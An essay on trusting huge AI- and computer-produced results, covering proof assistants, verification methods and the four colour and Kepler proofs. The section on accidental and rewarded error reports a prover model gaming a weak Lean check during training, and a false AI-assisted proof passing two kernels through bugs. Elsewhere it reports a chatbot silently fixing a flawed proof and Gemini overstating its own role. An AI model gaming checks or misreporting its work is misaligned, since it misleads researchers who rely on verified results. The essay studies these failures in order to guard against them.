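# Trusting AI-produced results in computations too large for humans to recheck

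## What it takes to trust a result nobody can recheck

Mathematicians and physicists usually come to believe a result after other experts have read the argument and tried to find errors in it. This doesn't work when a computer did millions of the steps or the argument is too long for any referee to follow. Researchers have had to decide whether to believe such results since at least the 1970s, and they have developed a few methods for doing so. AI systems now produce many results of this kind, so the methods matter to many more people than the specialists who devised them.

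Some results are too large for people to recheck because they involve so many cases. The 1976 computer proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, had to check well over a thousand arrangements of countries. Other results require too many difficult integrals. Physicists predict the strength of the electron's magnetism by adding up increasingly complex corrections, and the fifth level of correction alone has 12,672 diagrams, each of which stands for an integral over many variables. Simulations are even harder to recheck. Lattice QCD, which computes the behaviour of quarks and gluons (the constituents of protons) on a grid of space-time points, might use 100 points along each of four directions. That makes 100 million points and roughly three billion numbers for one snapshot of the gluon field, and a calculation averages over hundreds or thousands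 of snapshots.

Some arguments are too long for a person to recheck. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is 17 million lines of code long, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half, and the reader would probably understand very little of the proof at that speed.

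### Three questions inside "is it right?"

People who ask whether such a result is right are usually asking several things at once.

One question is whether the claim is the one we meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog about Lean, a program that checks proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ once n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that appear to state this for all natural numbers. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. No proof of it could pass, which gives some protection, but a mistake that made the statement true and easy to prove could lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language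 Reference, warns that Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the intended statement. Physicists face the same question when they ask whether the number a program prints is the quantity that the experiment measured.

The next question is whether the derivation is valid, meaning that every step follows from what came before. The answer can differ between a proof on paper and its translation into a formal language. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked a chatbot to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so, and the result passed Lean's check. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the argument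 on paper is still wrong, so passing Lean's check did not show that the original proof was valid.

The last question is whether we understand why the result holds. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that solving problems, verifying the solutions and understanding them used to go together so reliably that mathematicians could pursue one and get the others along the way. He expects this to change, and thinks the field may soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. Understanding still matters after a machine has confirmed a proof, because a person who sees why a theorem holds will often notice when somebody has stated it too broadly, or when it conflicts with something else in the field. If no one understands the proof, the other checks have to catch these problems.

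### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language so that a machine can check every logical step. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Isabelle. The formal statement is the theorem as written in that language. It is distinct from both its proof and the ordinary English sentence it is supposed to capture.

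Here is a toy proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Suppose a = 2m and b = 2n, where m and n are whole numbers.

1. a + b = 2m + 2n, by substituting for a and b.
2. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), by the distributive law.
3. a + b = 2(m + n), by joining lines 1 and 2.

To check line 2, a machine looks up the distributive law, xy + xz = x(y + z) for any numbers x, y and z. It substitutes 2, m and n, and compares the result with line 2, symbol by symbol. If the line had read 2(m + n + 1), the comparison would have failed and the machine would have rejected the proof. The check requires no judgment about whether the claim is plausible and no understanding of what the concept "even" is for. Real proof assistants use a more restricted language and much smaller steps, which is a large part of why formal proofs are so long, but they still check each step by this kind of mechanical comparison.

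The kernel is the part of the program that does the comparing. A great deal of other software around it searches for proofs, fills in routine steps and translates convenient notation into the basic language underneath, but none of that software needs to be correct. In *Lean*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A bug in the surrounding software should at worst produce a bad proof, which the kernel then rejects. For the same reason, it makes little difference to the kernel whether a proof came from a person or a language model.

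The trusted base is everything that has to be right, without a further check, for the verdict to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the kernel and the axioms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that if a file declares a claim as an axiom, anyone can then "prove" the claim by citing it. For the most suspicious cases, Lean has a tool called comparator. It builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one written down beforehand in a separate trusted file. Even then, according to The Lean Language Reference, the user still has to trust the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the absence of human error in the trusted file. The tool's documentation on the Lean package site adds the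 operating system and the hardware. This list is short compared with 17 million lines, and the method appeals to people because they can concentrate their suspicion on a few components that thousands of other proofs also use.

Until recently the obstacle was labour, because turning a published proof into a formal one could take experts months or years. Autoformalisation, in which an AI system does the translating, has cut that time drastically. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that the start-up Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss only a paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions and got back around 120,000 lines of Lean.

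### Four kinds of check

Formal proof is the most thorough of the methods and the most demanding. Somebody has to define every concept in the statement down to the axioms, and many areas of mathematics don't yet have libraries of these definitions. Formal proof can also miss a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended claim, or a fault in the trusted base. It is of little direct use for something like a lattice simulation, whose output is a statistical estimate rather than a theorem.

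A certificate is extra data, supplied with an answer, that lets a simple program confirm the answer without repeating the search for it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding those two factors had taken years of spare time, but anyone can do the multiplication by hand. However, many problems don't admit such short evidence. A certificate also confirms only the exact claim it was made for. Cole's multiplication shows that the number has factors, but not that those factors are themselves prime. And if someone enters the wrong number into the checking program, even a valid certificate is no evidence about the intended one.

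When there is no certificate, people can do the calculation again. Independent recomputation means getting the same result with different people, methods or code, and it usually takes about as much work as the original calculation. It is very good at catching slips, because two teams rarely make the same slip and get the same wrong number, but it misses errors the teams share. If both teams copy a wrong formula from the same textbook, or call the same faulty software library, they will agree, and everyone will be more confident in the wrong result. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the teams had less in common, but how much they had in common can be surprisingly hard to find out.

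A consistency constraint is a property that every correct answer must have, and that someone can test without knowing the answer. For example, a probability can't exceed 1, and a physical prediction can't depend on the choice of units. Schoolchildren used to check multiplication by casting out nines, which means replacing each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until a single digit is left, and seeing whether the multiplication still works. For 47 × 83 = 3,901, both factors reduce to 2, the product reduces to 4, and 2 × 2 = 4, so the answer passes. But 3,091 also passes, since swapping digits doesn't change their sum, and so will about one in nine random wrong answers. Constraints in general take little work to check and can prove an answer wrong, but they miss any error that preserves the property, so a constraint is more useful the more wrong answers it rules out.

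### Results that arrive faster than experts can read them

Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that 2025 was when AI "really started being useful" for many tasks in mathematics. By mid-2026 there was controlled evidence from the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution to seven of the ten problems. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

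In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results, picked from attempts on about 4,000 open problems, with an average of about three hours of computing per result. Buzzard, writing a month later, counts 722 papers. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the claims in the papers. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Buzzard's Xena post attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error, in papers that had no Lean code.

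Formal proofs have grown in the same way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, produced a checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. When Buzzard tried to run the check, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

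Human attention has not kept up with the supply of AI-generated proofs. Tao notes that a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of them. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have no expert volunteering to vouch for them, and in several cases the submitters have said that they aren't qualified to judge.

### Accidental error and rewarded error

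The people who produced the older computer-assisted results sometimes made mistakes, and they wanted to be believed. But nobody had put them through thousands of rounds of trial and error against the check that would judge their work, so where their mistakes fell had nothing to do with where the check was weak. A small gap in a check lets few mistakes of that kind through.

Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI systems, breaks this assumption. The system produces many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If the system is rewarded for passing a check, it can also earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check, and training will tend to find such flaws.

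The Chinese company Meituan watched this happen. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, were training a model to write Lean proofs when, around the 80th step of training, its success rate suddenly shot up. Their check confirmed that the Lean code was acceptable and that the target theorem was unaltered, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem, and the model had learned to cheat there. The researchers wrote a stricter check that inspected the structure of the code, went back to step 80, and trained again. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 problems:

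| | Lean accepts the code | Theorem also unaltered | Also passes the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the weak check | 97.9% | 97.6% | 27.9% |
| Model trained on the repaired check | 69.8% | 68.6% | 48.7% |

The weak check overstated the first model's ability and ranked the two models in the wrong order, with the worse prover ahead by almost 30 points. A check that fails at random would add noise to such a comparison, but a check that the model has trained against can reverse the ranking.

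The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This classification is about which precautions to take and needn't imply anything about intent.

The usual argument for checking a result twice is also weaker when the producer is rewarded for errors that get through. If two programs each miss one accidental error in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will miss the same error about once in a million. That calculation doesn't hold for a producer that can search for a proof that gets past both. In July 2026, a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel written by a different programmer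 in a different language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two kernels had unrelated bugs, and that the proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and nanoda wrongly accepted. The then-current version of nanoda already had the fix. Ramana Kumar, who published the proof, thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

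## The four colour theorem: from a distrusted program to a checked proof

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a corner don't count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether four colours are always enough, after colouring a map of the counties of England. Mathematicians have since proved the theorem several times by the same basic strategy, and the early proofs differed most in how people checked them. All the known mistakes in this work were accidental.

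### The strategy

Every known proof starts by supposing that the theorem is false. Some maps would then need five colours, and the one with the fewest countries is called the smallest counterexample. Any map with fewer countries needs only four colours, and the proof uses this fact to show that the smallest counterexample can't exist.

A configuration is a small group of adjoining countries in a particular arrangement. It is reducible if the smallest counterexample to the theorem can't contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible proves the theorem, because the smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration that it can't contain.

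In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe showed that a single country with four neighbours is reducible. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), the newest proof, still uses his short argument. Suppose the smallest counterexample contains such a country, Q. Shrinking Q until it vanishes leaves a map with one country fewer, so four colours are enough for that map. When Q is put back, it can take the fourth colour if its neighbours use only three. Otherwise its neighbours all have different colours, say red to the north, blue to the east, green to the south and yellow to the west.

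1. Start at the northern neighbour and collect every country that you can reach by passing only through red and green countries. This group is a Kempe chain.
2. If the chain doesn't include the southern neighbour, swap red and green throughout it. This causes no clashes, because every country bordering the chain is blue or yellow. The northern neighbour is now green, so Q can be red.
3. If the chain does include the southern neighbour, then the chain and Q form a closed loop, with the eastern neighbour on one side and the western on the other. A blue-and-yellow chain that starts in the east can't cross the loop to reach the west. Swap blue and yellow in that chain. The eastern neighbour is now yellow, so Q can be blue.

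Either way, four colours are enough for the whole map, so it wasn't a counterexample.

The proof only needs to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every junction. In such a map with F countries, Euler's formula gives an average of 6 − 12/F sides per country. This is less than six, so some country must have five sides or fewer. Kempe believed he could reduce all of these cases, but with five neighbours he needed two swaps at once, and one swap can break up the chain that the other relies on. The proof stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the gap in 1890.

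Later mathematicians gave up on the single pentagon and looked for larger configurations. In 1913 George Birkhoff reduced a diamond of four pentagons surrounded by a ring of six countries. Of the 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring, 16 extend directly to the diamond and the other 15 do so after suitable swaps.

Computers test larger configurations in much the same way. The program first marks every colouring of the ring that extends to the countries inside. It then marks any unmarked colouring that a colour swap can always turn into a marked one, whatever the rest of the map looks like. It repeats this step until every colouring has a mark, which makes the configuration reducible, or until a round adds no new marks, which means this method has failed. The work grows quickly with the size of the ring, and a ring of 14 countries already has 199,291 colourings.

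Proving that a set is unavoidable takes a different technique, discharging, which the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch developed. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) gives a small example, a proof that every map contains a country with fewer than five sides, two adjacent pentagons, or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Suppose some map contains none of these, and give each country with k sides a charge of 6 − k. Euler's formula makes the total charge 12. Each pentagon starts with a charge of 1, and all its neighbours have at least seven sides. It then gives a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, which leaves pentagons with no charge. Hexagons also have none. A heptagon started at −1, so it would need six pentagons among its seven neighbours to become positive, and then two of those pentagons would be adjacent. Larger countries started lower and also stay negative.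 So no country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

### Appel and Haken

By 1970 Heesch had a discharging method that left about 8,900 configurations to test, with rings of up to 18 countries. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois later estimated that testing a thousand rings of that size would take a fast computer about 11 years.

In 1971 the theorem briefly appeared to be proved. Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had found that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible by colour swaps. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations already found to be reducible. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and after 26 hours the computer found that the configuration was not reducible in that way. The entry in Heesch's list was wrong, and the proof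 failed because it depended on that entry.

Appel and Haken's proof, announced in 1976, was much less fragile. Most researchers had been collecting reducible configurations and hoping to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Appel and Haken began instead by looking for an unavoidable set whose members seemed likely to be reducible, and changed the discharging rules when a member caused trouble. Their final version had 487 rules. They analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged countries by hand, and used about 1,200 hours of computer time on reducibility. The first version of the set had 1,936 configurations, and they published 1,482 after removing repeats and configurations that contained a smaller one from the set. They estimated that checking the computer's output by hand for one of the harder configurations would take a person about five years of full-time work.

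People could at least read the manual part. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month on the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos. She corrected all but 50 herself, and repairing the rest took five days.

Haken found this reassuring, and spoke of the proof's "incredible stability". If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could usually replace it with others. They had already done this routinely whenever a configuration used up its time limit of 30 or 90 minutes, depending on the computer. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) later examined 15,165 configurations that met two simple conditions suggested by Heesch's work, and managed to reduce 14,051 of them, or about 93%, so a suitable replacement probably exists for most failures.

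But this only means that the proof would be easy to repair. A proof with an irreducible configuration is invalid until someone finds and replaces that configuration. Haken's argument also works best for isolated faults. If a bug in the reducibility program made it accept bad configurations, it could accept bad replacements too. If the manual analysis had overlooked a whole type of neighbourhood, nobody would have known there was anything to replace. Kempe's error was of this more serious kind, since one bad step invalidated his treatment of every pentagon.

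In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student checking parts of the proof, found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. Appel and Haken published a corrected and expanded version as a book in 1989. According to Wilson, nobody has found another significant error. The lack of further errors is weaker evidence for the proof than it sounds, because for many years nobody had independently checked the whole manual part.

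### A proof that other people could run

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out in 1993 to convince themselves that the theorem was true. They started reading Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. Testing the reducible configurations would have meant writing a lot of software and typing in descriptions of more than 1,400 graphs, and they considered the part checked by hand even more doubtful. In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996) they explain that it seemed "easier, and more fun, to make up our own proof", which took them a year.

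Their version needs 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. The case analysis that Appel and Haken had done by hand became about 13,000 lines in a format that a computer could check in about 20 minutes. The reducibility tests took about three hours on a workstation of the time. They put the programs and data online so anyone could repeat the work.

Robertson and colleagues could have used a smaller unavoidable set, of 591 configurations, which they had found using every known method of reduction. Some of those methods replace a configuration with a smaller piece of map, and someone must then check that the replacement doesn't create a country that borders itself. They wanted to do this check by hand and thought that the general version was too complicated and dangerous, so they allowed only replacements that were easy to check, which made the set larger. Their programs also read the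 configurations from a file, while readers saw drawings in an appendix, and the two might not match. They therefore defined the official list as the one in the file, and had the computer repeat the check that they had made by eye on the drawings.

Unlike the old proof, the new one was independently recomputed. The team used two separate programs for reducibility and compared intermediate numbers as well as final results. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, then wrote his own programs in a different language and ran them on two types of processor. Their results agreed with the originals. However, all the programs tested the same two statements, and the link between those statements and the theorem was ordinary mathematics done by hand. The paper omits the proof of one "folklore" result on the grounds that it is straightforward but lengthy. The programs could all have agreed even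 if the link to the theorem had been faulty.

### Proving the program correct

In April 1986 the computer scientist John McCarthy drafted a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* that proposed using computers more. He wrote that the goal should be a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program gives a positive answer. Another program could check that proof.

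Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research did essentially this. In *Formal Proof* (2008), he points out that rerunning the same code is weak evidence because it can't reveal a programmer's mistake. In 2000 he began by proving that part of Robertson and colleagues' code was correct. But a program is correct only relative to a specification, a precise description of what it should do, so he also had to ask whether the specification was right. To settle this, he formalised the entire proof of the theorem. The rest of the proof has to use the specification, so if the specification is too weak, the proof can't be completed. He finished in 2005, using Coq (now Rocq).

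Reducibility works as follows in this proof:

1. Coq's language includes a small programming language, in which Gonthier wrote a program that takes a configuration and returns true or false.
2. Separately, he defined in mathematical terms what it means for a configuration to be reducible.
3. He proved that whenever the program returns true, the configuration is reducible.
4. Coq then runs the program on each of the 633 configurations as part of checking the proof.

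The last step is possible because Coq treats an expression and its computed value as interchangeable. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it is enough to cite the rule that everything equals itself, since Coq calculates 2 + 2 and is left with 4 = 4. Similarly, the claim that the program returns true for a given configuration becomes true = true once Coq has run the program. Writing out the full argument for one of the configurations with a ring of 14 would require more than 20 million cases. The Coq proof has two logical steps and took an hour of computing in 2005.

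In step 3, Gonthier ruled out only the dangerous mistake, in which the program wrongly returns true. If it wrongly returned false, the proof would be incomplete and he would notice.

The computer's part of the proof, which had worried critics most, turned out to be the easiest to formalise. Reducibility took a few months of part-time work, while the graph theory, including facts about flat maps that seem obvious in a picture, took a few years. Gonthier also avoided using the folklore result that Robertson and colleagues had left unproved.

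A sceptical reader must still check that the formal statement is the four colour theorem. Gonthier first proved a version about abstract structures called hypermaps, but its statement relied on about 5,000 lines of definitions. To make the statement quicker to review, he added a proof for ordinary regions of the plane. His 2005 report, *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, puts the necessary reading at about 30 lines on maps and 200 on the real numbers, out of some 60,000. These lines need careful reading. If the definition of neighbours included countries that meet only at a corner, for example, four squares around a point and the region outside them would need five colours.

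Readers also have to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built it, but none of these is specific to this theorem. In 1976 they had to trust a program written only to prove the four colour theorem.

Formal proof is slow, which is one reason why researchers don't always use it, even after Gonthier's success and the later Flyspeck project on the Kepler conjecture. Checking Gonthier's proof in Coq took three days, whereas Robertson and colleagues' programs had taken about three hours on the computers of a decade earlier. Inoue and colleagues' 2026 proof involves a far larger computation. It shows that a large map contains many separate reducible configurations, which allows maps to be coloured much faster. The proof uses 8,202 configurations, and its programs cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by grouping them, which takes a couple of hours on a 256-core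 computer.

Inoue and colleagues decided against a formal proof because they needed a language as fast as C++, and checking C++ code in a proof assistant would first require an accepted formal account of the language and its libraries. Gonthier avoided that problem by rewriting the programs in Coq's own language, so the main obstacle is probably speed. Inoue and colleagues instead ask readers to check the algorithms on paper, compare them with the code, and run it. They also had Google's Gemini check the work, but warn that this guarantees nothing. Gemini suggested a bolder description of its own role, which refers to software that "flawlessly executes the deductive mathematics".

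### The dispute over surveyability

When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in 1976, the audience applauded politely, and many mathematicians said they were uneasy about the computer's role. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned this unease into an argument in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody can do this with the reducibility calculations. Readers believe them because they trust the computer and its program, and evidence that a machine is reliable comes from experience, as evidence does in physics. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem as proved has let a kind of experiment into mathematics and changed what "proof" means.

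Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who come to trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. An appeal to a computer has the same form. For Tymoczko, the difference is that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematics had always had the experimental element that bothered Tymoczko. Ordinary proofs contain calculations too, and someone who relies on a long calculation has to believe, from experience, that the person doing it followed the method correctly and copied the result down accurately. Kempe's proof supports their view, since it was short enough for anyone to survey and its central error still survived for 11 years.

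Tyler Burge made a deeper objection in 1998. People need their eyes to read a proof, but seeing it only gives them access to the reasoning and isn't part of what justifies the conclusion. Burge argued that relying on a computer can work similarly, because people are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless they have a reason to doubt it. On this view, knowledge from a computer proof can be as independent of experience as other mathematical knowledge. But an AI system that has trained against the check it needs to pass gives people a specific reason for doubt, so they lose that entitlement.

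Formal proof answers only part of Tymoczko's objection. Gonthier's proof is no more surveyable than its predecessors, and Coq doesn't even record the individual steps of the computations in the finished proof. But readers now have to take less from experience. They no longer have to trust that a particular programmer tested reducibility correctly, because the correctness of the test is now a theorem, though they still have to rely on experience to believe that Coq and the computer worked properly.

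The mathematician Benjamin Friedman thinks even this requires too much trust. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he responds to OpenAI's October release of mathematical results. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but says that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he holds that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. Friedman finds Lean, which automates the sceptic's part, an unsatisfying substitute for a human sceptic.

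Friedman is right that accepting a Lean verdict without looking further means taking something on authority. But his standard also rules out a lot of ordinary mathematical knowledge, since mathematicians regularly cite theorems whose proofs they haven't studied. A formal proof also gives a doubter more to check than Simon's word does. With Gonthier's proof, a doubter can read the 230 lines behind the statement, run the check again, or have other software recheck the stored proof, all without having to judge Gonthier's competence.

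Friedman's point is stronger when applied to understanding, since a human sceptic can ask why a claim should be true. The writer and mathematician Ian Stewart complained that Appel and Haken's proof made the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", and checking the proof by machine does not explain why the theorem holds. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) counts the theorem among the problems that mathematicians keep returning to long after they are solved. Gonthier did gain some insight from formalising it, including what he believed was a new way to define flatness for abstract maps, but that insight came from the years he spent working out how to state and prove the "obvious" facts. A mathematician who hands the formalisation to an AI system may get the same assurance that the theorem is true without gaining that insight.

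## The Kepler conjecture: when the referees gave up

In a 1611 booklet about why snowflakes have six sides, Johannes Kepler claimed that the tightest way to pack equal balls is to stack them like cannonballs in a pyramid. This arrangement, the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74.05%. The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser. Shifting some layers of the stack gives infinitely many other packings that are just as dense.

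In Kepler's packing, each ball fills 74.05% of the space that is closer to its centre than to any other ball's. A ball can fill more than that if its neighbours are placed so that this space is a regular dodecahedron. A proof therefore can't work by showing that no ball exceeds 74.05%, although the equivalent argument works for circles in the plane. The dodecahedral arrangement can't continue throughout space, so a proof has to show that tight packing in one place forces looser packing nearby.

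The Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth worked out a detailed strategy for proving the conjecture in 1953 and was the first to suggest using a computer. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, a critical retrospective, Hales (2022) recalls hoping for quick publication because the problem had a history of false claims. He had published counterexamples to one of them, by Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley.

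### Three computations

Like the proofs of the four colour theorem, this one reduces the possible counterexamples to a finite list and eliminates them one by one. In the version that Hales and his collaborators later formalised, every ball has radius 1, and the argument goes as follows:

1. A rule for dividing space into cells reduces the conjecture to a claim about one ball and its neighbours. A neighbour scores 1 if it touches the central ball, so that their centres are 2 apart. The score falls steadily to 0 as that distance grows to 2.52. The claim is that the total never exceeds 12. In Kepler's packing every ball touches exactly 12 others, so the total is exactly 12.
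2. Suppose some arrangement scores more than 12. The neighbours and the links between them form a graph, a network of points and lines on a sphere. This graph must satisfy a long list of conditions, and graphs that do so are called tame. A computer lists all of them.
3. For each tame graph, a computer writes down inequalities that the distances and angles would have to satisfy, and shows by linear programming that they can't all hold at once.
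4. Several of these steps rely on nonlinear inequalities, about a thousand in the original proof, which a computer also has to prove.

### Twelve referees

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked Hales to submit the proof. Most journals use one to three referees, but MacPherson assigned a dozen, according to a book chapter on the National Academies website. Fejes Tóth's son Gábor led them, and they did most of the work in a three-year seminar in Budapest. The mathematician Emily Riehl writes in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that the panel reported after four years that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales writes that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

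The 99% was a judgement, and it is hard to say how reliable it was. According to the foreword to the full published proof, the referees had examined specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct every time. This is good evidence about a typical assertion, but a single false assertion can invalidate a proof. If one assertion in a thousand were false, a referee who checked a hundred at random would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

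The code was even harder to review than the text. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2010) reports that Hales wrote more than 50,000 lines in several languages and Ferguson another 137,000, many of them copied from one place to another. By comparison, the second-generation proof of the four colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines of C. The computers of the time could barely finish the job, so Hales and Ferguson optimised their programs heavily, often without adding comments. In at least 400 places the code changed how the processor rounded numbers, and each change affected all arithmetic until the next one. Some calculations that the proof cites are difficult to find in the code.

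As a precaution, Hales and Ferguson had written separate programs for the nonlinear inequalities and compared the results. This protected against errors in either program, but not against a mistake in the list of inequalities. The published listings turned out to contain typos.

The referees had not fully certified the proof when the *Annals* published an abridged version in 2005 and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full version in 2006. The *Annals* editors also adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs, which is still on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. The computer part "may not be checked line-by-line", but they look at how the authors have guarded against errors, for example with interval arithmetic, repeated calculations and "surveyable" code. Code is surveyable if an interested person can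 readily check that it does essentially what the authors claim. This is a much weaker requirement than the one philosophers had proposed, that a person could follow every step of the proof, but it would probably have been hard to show that Hales and Ferguson's original code met even the weaker one. Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* now also require authors to declare any use of AI and to take full responsibility for the paper.

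### Flyspeck

In January 2003, years before his proof was published in full, Hales announced a project to prove the conjecture formally and so bypass the referees. Its name, Flyspeck, comes from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work. On 10 August 2014, the team announced that it had finished. The project had taken about 20 work-years and produced roughly half a million lines of code.

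Hales didn't want to copy the old proof into a proof assistant line by line. His first attempt to write it out in enough detail reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 the French mathematician Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide space into cells, which shortened the text but added cases and lengthened the computations. Hales rewrote the proof around Marchal's method, as a "blueprint" for the formal version.

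Most of the formal proof is in HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of a few hundred lines. The team worked to keep the formal statement short. It says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of ball centres within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

This is the Kepler conjecture because a bound on the number of balls also bounds their density. A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and a spherical container of radius r has volume 4πr³/3, so N balls fill about N/r³ of the container. Dividing the bound by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The last term allows for balls that stick out of the container, and it goes to zero as the container grows. Because the statement is about the number of centres, a reader can check it without knowing how HOL Light defines volume.

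*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the project's official account, reports that HOL Light takes about five hours to check the main argument, which assumes the results of the computations. Mark Adams exported a recording of this argument to HOL Zero, a related proof assistant, which also accepted it.

### Proving an inequality at infinitely many points

A typical inequality in the proof has up to six variables, since six edge lengths determine the shape of a tetrahedron. It has to hold at every point of a box-shaped region, and no computer can test infinitely many points one at a time. Interval arithmetic handles whole ranges by replacing each number with an interval that is certain to contain it, always rounding outwards. If x is between 1 and 2, and y is between 3 and 5, then x + y is between 4 and 7.

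Hales, Adams and colleagues use the example of x − arctan x, for x between 1 and 2. Suppose we want to prove that this expression is always positive. On this range, arctan x is between 0.785 and 1.108. Subtracting the intervals gives a result between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't prove it because the interval includes negative numbers. The true minimum is about 0.215, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so it allows x to be 1 in one place and 2 in the other.

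One remedy is to cut the range in half. For x between 1 and 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.983, so the difference is at least 0.017. For x between 1.5 and 2, it is at least 0.392. Both bounds are positive, which proves the claim. But halving every side of a six-dimensional box gives 64 smaller boxes, and some of these may need halving again.

The programs therefore also use slopes. At the midpoint, x = 1.5, the function is between 0.517 and 0.518 and its slope is at most 0.693. Its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is never larger than 0.5 in size anywhere on the range. No point is more than 0.5 from the midpoint, so the function can differ from its midpoint value by at most

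0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.409.

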